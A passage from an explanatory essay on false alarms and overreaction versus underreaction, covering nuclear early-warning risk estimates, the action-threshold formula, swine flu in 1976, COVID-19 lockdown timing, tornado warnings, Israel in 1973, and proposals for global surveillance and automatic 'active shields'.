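The estimated chance that officers raise an alarm to the top level behaves similarly. If there were two Threat Assessment Conferences a year for 37 years and officers raised none of them, the average estimate would be 1 in 76. With one conference a year, it would be 1 in 39. Halving the number of alarms therefore nearly doubles the estimated danger of each one, and the estimated total danger hardly changes. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that, in their results, this effect partly offsets the benefit of fewer false alarms. The effect comes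 from having less evidence, so it isn't a reason to think that better sensors are useless.

For terrorism, the researchers used a survey of security experts and three probabilities that could take any value from 0 to 100%, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". These guesses matter little because ordinary false alarms were far more common in the model. But they assumed that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis, although a group that wanted to start a war might do so.

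Barrett and colleagues thought their figures for crises and terrorism were probably too high, but the total might be too low because their model leaves out many possible failures. They wrote before Russia annexed Crimea and invaded Ukraine, so their figure for crises looks less excessive now.

Two similar estimates give this one only limited support, because they also count wars that begin without a false alarm. The engineer Martin Hellman, whose work supplied the figures for crises, put the chance of nuclear war between the two countries from all causes at roughly 1% a year. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) calculated that the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been more than 50%, which is about 1% a year or more. If these estimates are right, the risk from false alarms alone should be lower than 1% a year.

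### Moving submarines and lowering alert levels

Barrett and colleagues also used the model to test two ways of reducing the risk. In the first, a country keeps its missile submarines so far from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. This gives officers more time to explain false alarms but doesn't prevent them. In the second, which Pavel Podvig proposed, a country secretly takes its forces off high alert for part of the time; the researchers tested half the time. The table gives the median annual chance of war.

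| Measure | Neither country | One country | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distant submarines** | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Distant submarines, if false alarms are dangerous only in a crisis | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| **Lower alert half the time** | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Lower alert half the time, if false alarms are dangerous only in a crisis | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

These comparisons are more trustworthy than the percentages, because a wrong guess about how readily leaders would launch affects every column similarly. Moving submarines reduces the risk more, and it helps even if only one country does it. The result for lower alert levels is less informative because the researchers assumed that a country on lower alert would not launch after a false alarm, so halving the time on alert was bound to roughly halve the risk.

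Each measure also creates a new danger that the model leaves out. Once a country expects its rival's submarines to stay far away, the rival could bring one close and launch a surprise attack. Changing alert levels in secret avoids the race to rearm that opponents of lower alert levels worry about, because neither side knows when the other is unprepared. But if one side learned to detect the changes, it could attack while the other was unprepared.

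### Why the 2018 model gives no total

A nuclear war could also begin without a false alarm. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) extended the fault tree to all nuclear-armed states and 14 scenarios.

In six of the 14 scenarios, a state launches a nuclear first strike knowing that it is not under nuclear attack. These begin with a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis, each of which can escalate deliberately or inadvertently. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that another state has already attacked it with nuclear weapons. Four of these eight begin with a real nuclear explosion that isn't an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist's bomb. The other four are false alarms caused by a military exercise, a harmless civilian event, human error or a technical fault.

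Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents, perhaps the largest such collection at the time. Only one was a nuclear war, the bombing of Japan in 1945. Dividing one war by 72 years of nuclear weapons gives a rate of about 1.4% a year. They reject this as a guide to the future because only one country had nuclear weapons in 1945, so nobody could retaliate with them.

They give no total probability because they would have had to guess too many of the inputs, and the answer would probably have been badly wrong. Incidents show how often a dangerous sequence begins, but estimating how often one would end in war requires judging how close each incident came, and experts disagree about that. The collection of incidents also covers the United States better than more secretive countries.

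Even classifying the incidents by cause is difficult. Baum and colleagues cite the NORAD alarm of November 1979 as an example of human error, but investigators never established whether a person or the equipment was at fault.

A submarine incident during the Cuban missile crisis illustrates the disagreement about how close the world has come to nuclear war. American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. In others, Arkhipov helped to calm an angry Savitsky and the submarine was never close to firing.

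### Luck or prudence

The best-known argument that the world has been lucky to avoid nuclear war is *Too Close for Comfort*, a report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) for the research institute Chatham House. It lists 13 incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. Only four began with a missile-warning system, in November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995. The others include wars, a failed coup and a spy's false warning. The report concludes that the world "has, indeed, been lucky", and that individuals have prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying the rules.

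The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), which examined dozens of alleged close calls since 1945, both nuclear crises and technical incidents. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful and responsible, and that none of the episodes had come very close to nuclear war.

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 can support either conclusion. Lewis and colleagues count it as a case of near nuclear use. On their view of individual judgement, the outcome depended on Stanislav Petrov being on duty, and an officer who followed the computer could have made it worse. Tertrais's general argument implies that a trained officer should be expected to be as cautious as Petrov was, and that his superiors, the radars and the political leaders would all have had to fail too for war to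 follow.

It is impossible to know whether another officer in Petrov's position would have acted as he did. On how much his choice mattered, the evidence favours Tertrais, because Petrov could not launch anything and the radars would soon have shown that no missiles were coming. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 also ended well short of a decision to launch. But Sagan's point about luck still applies, because none of these alarms came during an acute crisis. They are therefore little evidence of how the same careful people would have behaved in one.

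Weiner (2023) describes the reassuring view as the belief that deterrence "fails safe", which encourages people to treat malfunctions as exceptions they must tolerate for the sake of security. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, argues that luck deserves more serious study. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he writes that political and military leaders have long acknowledged its role, but scholars have failed to account for it. Overconfidence could increase the risk if officials stop looking for faults because earlier ones did no harm.

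The list of known incidents may understate or overstate the risk of nuclear war. Bennett notes that secrecy hides some close calls, so the true number is presumably higher than the public one, and he suggests that a fuller list could help set a lower limit on the risk. That works only if the listed incidents actually came close to causing a war. Several famous false alarms have become more dramatic in the retelling, and including them uncritically could overstate the danger.

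Some historians think the worst danger is past. Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. False alarms from technical faults should also become rarer as equipment improves, provided governments buy it wisely.

The 2013 model covers only the United States and Russia, but China is now building the ability to launch on warning. Because the model adds together the risk from each country's false alarms, a Chinese system as dangerous as each of the other two would raise the estimated risk by half, even if the American and Russian systems stayed the same. The true increase could be smaller, since China may keep fewer missiles ready to fire, or larger while its operators are still learning what triggers false alarms.

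### How little survival proves

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence that false alarms are safe. By a standard statistical rule, if n similar alarms have passed without a launch, the highest launch probability per alarm compatible with that record at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Serious alarms without a launch | Highest compatible chance of a launch for each alarm |
|---|---|
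| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

None of the five false alarms in November 1979, June 1980 (two), September 1983 and January 1995 led to a launch. If each had carried a 45% chance of a launch, the chance of getting through all five would have been 0.55⁵, or just over 5%. That is slightly above the usual 5% threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, so these five alarms alone can't rule out a risk that high.

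The true chance may be far below 45%. If each alarm had a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war, the world would get through all five 95% of the time, and at 10% it would do so 59% of the time. Survival is only about 1.6 times as likely at 1% as at 10%, so it is weak evidence for the lower figure. The actions of officers and leaders during each alarm are much better evidence, because they show how many steps remained before a launch.

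Barrett and colleagues applied the same rule to years instead of alarms. Thirty-seven years without an inadvertent war are compatible with an annual chance of up to 8%. That range includes their mean estimate of 2%, but also estimates four times as high or a thousand times lower.

### The anthropic shadow

Survival so far may be even weaker evidence that the risk is low if a nuclear war would have left nobody to record it. A disaster that always killed everyone would never appear in anyone's past, however common it was, so the historical record would make it look rarer than it is. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow". Baum and colleagues accept this argument and give it as one reason to suspect that the risk of nuclear war is higher than it appears from the record.

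To see how large the effect could be, imagine many possible histories since 1945, half of which include a nuclear war and all of which would have the same population without one. The share of living people with a nuclear war in their past depends on how many people survive it.

| People who survive a nuclear war | Living people with a nuclear war in their past, across all the histories |
|---|---|
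| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |
| None | 0% |

The main objection to applying the shadow to nuclear war is that it is strong only if almost everyone dies. A war between India and Pakistan, or a limited exchange between larger powers, would leave most of humanity alive, so the absence of such wars is ordinary evidence about how often they happen. A full-scale war between the United States and Russia could cause famine around the world, and some scientists have warned that it could lead to extinction. But a war that killed half of humanity would still leave billions of people alive to observe that it had happened.

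The anthropic shadow also hides few of the false alarms themselves. If 1 in 10 serious alarms led to extinction, survivors would still have records of the other nine. They would underestimate the number of alarms by only a tenth, and could study how officers handled each recorded alarm.

Some philosophers reject the argument even for disasters that would kill everyone. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen and survives because they all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they had missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival could be some evidence that the risk was low, even though no one could have observed extinction.

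Philosophers still disagree about such cases, but the answer matters little here. At most, the anthropic shadow means that survival is not evidence of safety, and it adds no evidence of danger. Getting through five alarms is only 1.6 times as likely if each alarm has a 1% chance of causing a launch as it is if each has a 10% chance, so discarding that evidence would barely change an estimate.

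## Overreaction compared with underreaction

To decide how readily to respond to an alarm, a government needs more than an estimate of how often false alarms would lead to war. It also has to compare the harm of responding to a threat that doesn't exist with the harm of ignoring one that does. Depending on the response, this comparison can favour acting on very slight evidence or waiting until almost no doubt remains.

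### The action threshold

Suppose an alarm has sounded and the chance that the threat is real is p. Let F be the extra harm of responding when there is no threat, compared with not responding. Let M be the extra harm of not responding when the threat is real, compared with responding. On average, responding causes (1 − p) × F of avoidable harm, and waiting causes p × M. Responding is the better choice when

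p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides and dividing by F + M gives

p > F / (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio of F to M, so both harms can be measured in deaths, money or any other shared unit. The values in this table are invented.

| Response | F | M | Action threshold | Needless responses worth accepting for each useful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
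| Cheap precaution, such as starting bombers' engines | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Costly precaution, such as evacuating a town | 1 | 10 | 9% | 10 |
| Response that does as much harm as it could prevent | 10 | 10 | 50% | 1 |
| Retaliatory nuclear launch | 100 | 10 | 91% | 0.1 |

In the earlier illustration of attack warnings, with a system that had one false alarm every five years, 0.05% of alarms were real in calm periods and 33% in a crisis. Neither figure comes close to justifying a launch. Even with the better system, which had one false alarm in 50 years, only 83% of alarms in a crisis were real. The minor precaution is easily justified in a crisis. In calm periods, it is not quite justified with the ordinary system, but it is with the better one, where 0.5% of alarms were real.

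M is easy to overestimate because it includes only the harm that a response would prevent, which can be far less than the harm the threat would do. A retaliatory launch can't stop warheads already in flight, but it can save missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos and perhaps destroy enemy weapons that have not yet been fired. If retaliation would only add to the deaths, M is zero or negative, and no level of certainty that the attack is real justifies launching on these terms. F, by contrast, includes the whole war that a mistaken launch would start.

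### The smoke detector principle

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse used similar reasoning to explain why people so often panic or vomit for no good reason. In *What's Your Law?* (2004), he proposed that the body should produce an all-or-none defence whenever the defence does less harm than it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a defence does 1 unit of harm every time it is used and prevents 1,001 units when the danger is real. It is worth using whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 1,001. Its net benefit in real danger is 1,000 units, as in the first row of the table.

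Nesse's smoke detector principle explains why useful defences often overreact. A household smoke detector that goes off whenever someone burns toast is a nuisance, but missing a fire can kill a family. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he couldn't at first believe his calculations, which showed that when defences do little harm, false alarms will vastly outnumber responses to real danger. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a warning system is badly designed.

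The smoke detector principle applies when the defence does much less harm than the threat. If the two do equal harm, the probability of a real threat needed to justify a response rises to 50%, and needless responses should be no more common than useful ones. A nuclear warning system can still tolerate frequent false alarms at its lower levels, where an alarm only brings officers to the telephone. Each further step does more harm if the alarm is false, so each needs a higher threshold. The American warning conferences of around 1980 roughly followed this pattern.

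A country's readiness to retaliate may affect how often it is attacked, whereas a smoke detector has no effect on how often fires start.

### Deterrence and the choice between policies

Supporters of launch on warning can object that the formula treats each alarm in isolation. A leader who waited for 91% certainty would almost never launch, and an enemy who knew this might be more willing to attack. A fair comparison of policies would count the wars that each one causes and prevents over many years.

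Suppose false alarms come once every five years and, under a policy of prompt launch, 1 in 1,000 leads to a launch. That produces two mistaken wars in 10,000 years. If deterrence limits real attacks to one in the same period, the total is three wars. Suppose also that waiting would prevent all the mistaken wars and that every war does equal harm. Prompt launch is then safer only if waiting would more than triple the number of real attacks. With one false alarm every 50 years, the total under prompt launch falls to 1.2 wars, so it would be safer if waiting increased real attacks by more than 20%.

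Deterrence can therefore justify a policy of prompt launch that looks reckless when judged by a single alarm, and better warning equipment strengthens the case for it. But nobody knows how much prompt launch reduces the chance of attack. The reduction is probably small for a country with submarines at sea, because an attacker already has to expect retaliation after its warheads land. Being ready to launch promptly could even make an attack more likely if the other side mistakes it for preparation to strike first.

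Carrying out the policy is also a problem. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that it can be right to intend a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out, because the intention alone may prevent the attack. A doubtful alarm would force a leader who had sincerely adopted such a policy to retaliate at 33% confidence or abandon the policy. Leaving the enemy uncertain about retaliation avoids some of this problem, but only if the leader is free to hold back and the enemy doesn't count on the leader doing so.

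### Always and never

Designers of nuclear weapons face a similar conflict, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want the weapons always to work when someone with proper authority orders their use, and never to work otherwise. A weapon that failed when properly ordered would be an underreaction, while one that worked without such an order would often be an overreaction.

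Coded locks help prevent unauthorised use because a crew can't arm a weapon without the code. But if an attack kills the people who hold the codes, the weapons may be useless. President Eisenhower dealt with a similar danger by giving some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him, which made mistaken or unauthorised use more likely. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later claimed that Strategic Air Command set its missiles' unlocking codes to eight zeros so that entering the codes couldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

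Putting missiles on submarines helps with both, but a stricter lock or an extra approval usually costs some speed or reliability.

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a new influenza virus infected army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. *The New Flu*, by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the episode for the US health secretary, describes the evidence officials had by March. One recruit had died, 13 had fallen ill, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught the virus. Investigators found no other human-to-human spread anywhere in the world. But the virus resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies against it.

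The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). According to *Sencer Decides*, another chapter by Neustadt and Fineberg, most of them put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. They did not discuss these figures at the meeting but gave them to the two researchers later. When one adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, nobody answered.

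Manufacturers needed a quick decision because they had to secure hens' eggs in which to grow the vaccine. David Sencer, the CDC's director, combined this urgent decision with a less urgent one, whether to vaccinate the whole population. His memo presented the choice as "go or no go".

In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg report that another adviser, Reuel Stallones, explained the committee's logic to them as a table with four cells. Public health suffered avoidable harm in only one cell, a pandemic without a vaccination programme. A programme without a pandemic counted as harmless. In the formula, this sets F to zero, so the action threshold is also zero and any possibility of a pandemic is enough to justify action.

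Vaccination began on 1 October 1976, but the feared swine flu pandemic never came. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that the programme vaccinated 45 million people in 10 weeks. Officials suspended it on 16 December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Schonberger and colleagues (1979) identified 532 patients who had fallen ill after a recent vaccination. Some would have developed the disorder anyway. The researchers estimated the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 extra cases. By most accounts, about 30 of the vaccinated patients died.

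The formula helps to judge the decision by what officials knew, which is fairer than judging it by the result. F was about 30 if only deaths are counted, though nobody could have known this in advance. Suppose the programme would have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic, a cautious figure given that the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly 100,000 Americans. The threshold would then be about 0.3%, well below the advisers' range of 2% to 20%, so vaccinating was better than doing nothing.

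Alexander's question pointed to a third option, making the vaccine and holding it until the virus reappeared. Compared with this, the only benefit of vaccinating at once was saving people who would have died during the delay. If there were 1,000 such people, the threshold would rise to 2.9%, which is within the advisers' range, and the choice would depend on probabilities they had not discussed. By October, eight months had passed without another outbreak, so the chance of a pandemic had presumably fallen.

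Sencer's staff had considered stockpiling vaccine and rejected it because immunity took two weeks to develop, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country in that time. Leading sceptics later claimed that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, but pandemic influenza can infect a great many people in that time, so stockpiling would have been risky.

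Neustadt and Fineberg suggested making the vaccine, preparing to use it, and starting mass vaccination automatically if a second outbreak reached a set size. This would probably have been the best policy, because it would have met the manufacturers' deadline without exposing 45 million people to the vaccine in response to a single outbreak.

Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate, but maintain that officials who are unsure how to protect people's lives should risk doing too much rather than too little. Officials also had a political reason to act. One quoted in *Cooper Endorses* thought no government could tell voters after a pandemic that it had done nothing because the chance was "just two or five percent". The people making such decisions weigh the blame they might receive as well as the harm to the public, and they can also be blamed for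 overreacting, as Sencer was when he lost his job.

### COVID-19 in early 2020

Governments underreacted to COVID-19 in 2020 despite early warnings. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, an automated system run from Boston Children's Hospital, flagged reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China, but rated their seriousness at only three out of five. The Canadian company BlueDot alerted its clients the next day. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, with fewer than 100 known cases outside China. Britain introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March.

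The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the British response as repeatedly "too little, too late". Limited testing kept ministers from realising how far the virus had spread, and many people believed the country was well prepared. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, which it estimated would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020.

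*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock et al., 2021) used a model to estimate that an earlier lockdown could have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. It could therefore have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. Locking down a week later would have led to an estimated 132,800 deaths. Delay increases deaths so much because infections were growing exponentially. If they double every three and a half days, a week's delay multiplies them by four.

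The Inquiry's executive summary said that modelling had "established" the lower death toll. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected to this wording in 2026. Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was too definitive, but stood by the conclusion that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives.

Other models also suggest that delay led to many more deaths. For England, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimates that there would have been 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June 2020 if all the measures had begun a week earlier. For Italy, *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* estimates 12,800 fewer deaths, a 44% reduction. These estimates cover only the first wave. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have made the second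 wave larger, unless the government had also acted earlier in the autumn.

The effect of a compulsory lockdown is also hard to separate from the effect of voluntary changes people had already made. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that British deaths had peaked by 10 April, while a graph shown to the prime minister had put the peak at around 15 to 20 April. People who died had typically caught the virus about three weeks earlier, so infections may have stopped growing before the compulsory lockdown could have had much effect.

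*Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* tries to separate the effect of voluntary behaviour change from that of compulsory closure. Spain recorded 23,467 deaths in the first 50 days of its epidemic. In the paper's model, there would have been 3,487 deaths if Spain had closed down two weeks earlier, and 11,430 if people had voluntarily changed their behaviour equally early. The evidence for acting earlier is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the action had to be compulsory.

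The same willingness to overreact would have had very different results in 1976 and 2020. In 1976 officials were responding to one outbreak, which had already died out. By mid-March 2020 hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed and the virus was spreading in Britain, so the remaining doubt was how bad the epidemic would be. A lockdown also does far more harm than a vaccination campaign if the threat turns out to be false, so hesitating in January was easier to defend than hesitating in March.

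### How one error can lead to the other

Acting late can make a harsher response necessary. The UK Inquiry thought that if Britain had introduced its voluntary restrictions sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. In the second English model, starting the measures a week earlier reduces the full lockdown from 69 days to 35. The Inquiry's chair rejected the criticism that the four British governments were wrong to lock down, but said their own earlier failures had left them no choice.

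False alarms may lead people to ignore real warnings, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. American tornado warnings are useful for studying this effect because forecasters issue so many and about three-quarters are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different proportions of warnings were false alarms. When that proportion was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths per tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. They found that false alarms and shorter warning times were about equally harmful. Forecasters therefore couldn't save lives just by moving the alarm threshold, because reducing false alarms would increase misses, and vice versa. According to The Christian Science Monitor, forecasters later raised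 the threshold anyway.

Surveys give weaker support for the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual proportion of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people there took shelter, or even how many false alarms they thought there had been. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. However, an earlier survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found less protective action in counties with more false alarms.

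Studies of deaths and injuries use recorded outcomes, but places with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to forecast or homes that are easier to destroy, and a statistical model may not fully adjust for this. Surveys measure behaviour more directly but rely on self-reports. A cry-wolf effect probably exists, but its size is uncertain, and one false alarm is unlikely to make most people ignore later warnings.

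False alarms also waste time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. F should include both this lost time and any loss of future trust, so a precaution that seems to have almost no downside may have a noticeably higher threshold if officials use it often.

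### Israel's warnings in May and October 1973

In the spring of 1973, Egyptian forces appeared to be preparing to cross the Suez Canal and attack Israel. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. David Elazar, the chief of staff, was less sure, and the army began a partial alert called Blue-White. It lasted until August and cost tens of millions of Israeli pounds, but no attack came.

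Egypt and Syria massed their forces again in the autumn, and Zeira again thought war unlikely. Israel raised the readiness of its regular forces on 5 October but did not call up most of its reserves, who made up the bulk of its army, until the following morning. The attack began that afternoon. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

A common explanation is that the false alarm in May weakened the response in October. It had made Zeira look right and Elazar look too anxious, and it had shown that mobilising was expensive. This fits Elazar's behaviour, since he prepared for war in May despite Zeira's judgement but deferred to it in October.

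The historian Uri Bar-Joseph puts more of the blame on Zeira. Zeira believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. According to Bar-Joseph, Zeira also let his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were operating and had picked up nothing, although he had not switched them on. If so, Elazar had a reason to relax in October that was unrelated to May. Israeli leaders also worried that mobilising might provoke a war or make Israel look like the aggressor.

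The May warning may not have been false. Some accounts hold that President Anwar Sadat had planned to attack in May and postponed it, and others that the Egyptian movements were a deception. If Sadat had planned to attack, Israeli intelligence had detected a real danger, and the lack of an attack was a poor reason to trust Zeira more. If the movements were a deception, Egypt deliberately caused a false alarm so that Israel would be more likely to miss a later attack, a tactic that tornado forecasters don't face.

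The false alarm in May probably contributed to the failure in October, but it can't fully explain that failure. Zeira held the same theory about Egypt before and after the false alarm, so he would probably have dismissed the October evidence even without the May alert.

### Conditions that make each error worse

An overreaction is much worse when nobody can reverse it, as with a missile launch. American officials could stop vaccinating in December 1976 but couldn't undo the 45 million vaccinations already given. Underreaction can be just as irreversible, since a government that locks down late can't save people who have already died. Where possible, the best response to a doubtful alarm is a step that officials can undo and that keeps stronger steps available, such as making a vaccine before deciding whether to use it.

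Having time to check an alarm reduces both overreaction and underreaction, provided the check is independent. Suppose a crisis alarm has a 1-in-3 chance of being real, and a second sensor would confirm 99% of real attacks. If the second sensor would also wrongly confirm 1% of false alarms, its confirmation raises the chance of a real attack to 98%, above the 91% threshold for a launch. If it shares some of the first sensor's weaknesses and would confirm 10% of false alarms, the chance rises only to 83%, and launching is still the worse choice. Waiting for such a check does almost no harm when an asteroid is years away, but it leads to many deaths in an epidemic that doubles twice a week.

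A large-scale medical response can cause hundreds of injuries from a rare side effect before anyone notices it. A trial with 5,000 volunteers has only about a 5% chance of including at least one person who develops a complication that affects 1 in 100,000. Underreaction does more harm when the threat can spread or strike everywhere at once, because no unaffected region remains to send help.

In extreme cases, either error could destroy civilisation. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) is about technologies that could greatly improve human life but might fail so badly that civilisation would not survive. If a protective response carries a risk of destroying civilisation and the threat does not, F is far larger than M and the action threshold approaches 100%. If the threat would also destroy civilisation and the response would reliably stop it, F and M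 are about equal and the threshold is near 50%. In that case, neither "better safe than sorry" nor "wait and see" is a useful rule, because each could lead to the same disaster.

Both errors are also more dangerous when people have little chance to learn from them. Tornado forecasters find out within hours whether a warning was right, and they issue enough warnings to be able to adjust their threshold for issuing them. South Korea responded slowly to an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015, then changed its laws so that laboratories could introduce new tests quickly, which helped it respond to COVID-19 in 2020. A mistaken nuclear launch or a missed asteroid might leave nobody able to make such corrections.

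Even when people survive to learn from a mistake, they can recognise a failure to act more easily than a needless response that appeared to work. If Americans had received the swine flu vaccine before the autumn of 1976 and no pandemic had followed, many would have credited the vaccine with preventing one.

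## A single global system with the power to act

The 1976 swine flu vaccinations harmed people in one country, and officials could suspend them once doctors noticed the side effect. Several writers have proposed protective systems that would cover the whole world and act against threats as well as report them, but nobody has built one. The damage a false alarm could cause depends on what the system treats as a threat, who can change that definition, and whether anyone can call off a mistaken response.

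### Bostrom's case for worldwide surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples, "easy nukes", is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries.

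Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction and couldn't be deterred. Punishing them afterwards would be useless, and governments couldn't restrict materials that everyone already owns, so the police would have to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack, which would mean watching everybody.

He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, deliberately given the Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious cases to a human officer, who can talk to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may be arrested. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

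In this version, most false alarms would lead to an awkward conversation. Bostrom also considers a harsher policy for states without full surveillance. They would jail anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

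Even that ratio would require a very accurate system. One person in a million is about 8,000 plotters worldwide. To jail no more than 100 innocent people for each plotter, the system could wrongly flag at most 1 person in 10,000, or 800,000 people. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, it would jail 8 million innocent people. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If the true figure were 1 in 100 million, there would be about 80 plotters, and even the more accurate system would jail 10,000 innocent people for each one.

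Bostrom's argument covers only activities that a very large majority strongly condemns, but whoever controls the software could add others. He concedes that surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people more guarded in what they say. He also proposes stronger global governance, because some states might refuse to watch their citizens, and domestic surveillance would not stop states from attacking each other. He accepts that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, people might never get to try an alternative.

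As a safeguard, he suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must permit the system to operate and officials see only the information they need. Any one of those parties could then stop the system, but could also do so by mistake or under pressure during a real emergency.

Bostrom wants governments to consider building the capability before they know of a specific threat, since a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. They could keep the system mostly switched off until they need it. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of control that someone would only have to turn on, but suggests that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. That is possible, though a panicking government could also seize the standby system. Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the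 dangers, and he says the strength of his argument depends on how likely black balls are.

### Active shields

Some threats might spread too quickly for an officer to review. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler worried about microscopic machines that could copy themselves. If their number doubled every hour, one machine would become nearly 17 million in a day. Drexler proposed "active shields", automatic defences that would find and destroy them much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Later writers extended the idea to engineered pathogens and swarms of drones.

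An immune system can attack the body it protects, as in allergies and autoimmune diseases. A shield could similarly destroy a vaccine factory or a harmless engineered microbe that resembled a weapon, and it might do so everywhere before anyone noticed the mistake.

Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* explains why such mistakes would be hard to avoid. Monitoring for nuclear tests is relatively easy because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to do something that looks like one. Biological weapons are harder to monitor because the same small laboratories and general-purpose equipment can make a medicine or a pathogen, and telling the two apart may require inspection at the level of molecules. A monitoring system would have to sort through far more harmless events, many of which would closely resemble the threat.

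The Foresight Institute wants different parties to run separate defensive shields instead of relying on a single one. It fears technologies that let a few people kill everyone, but also any central power strong enough to stop them. The economist Robin Hanson has warned that such a power could destroy civilisation by destroying itself. The separate shields would monitor each other as well as the outside world, and if one attacked without justification, the others would combine to shut it down.

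The parties would agree on published rules about what counts as a threat. Their sensors would encrypt what they collected and reveal only data that met those rules, as a bomb-sniffing dog reports explosives and ignores everything else in a bag. This would protect privacy but make errors harder to diagnose, because outsiders couldn't inspect the data that had led to a near miss. Correcting the rules could also be slow, because every party might have to accept a change before the shield stopped misfiring, whereas the Air Force could filter out the moon's echoes at Thule on its own authority.

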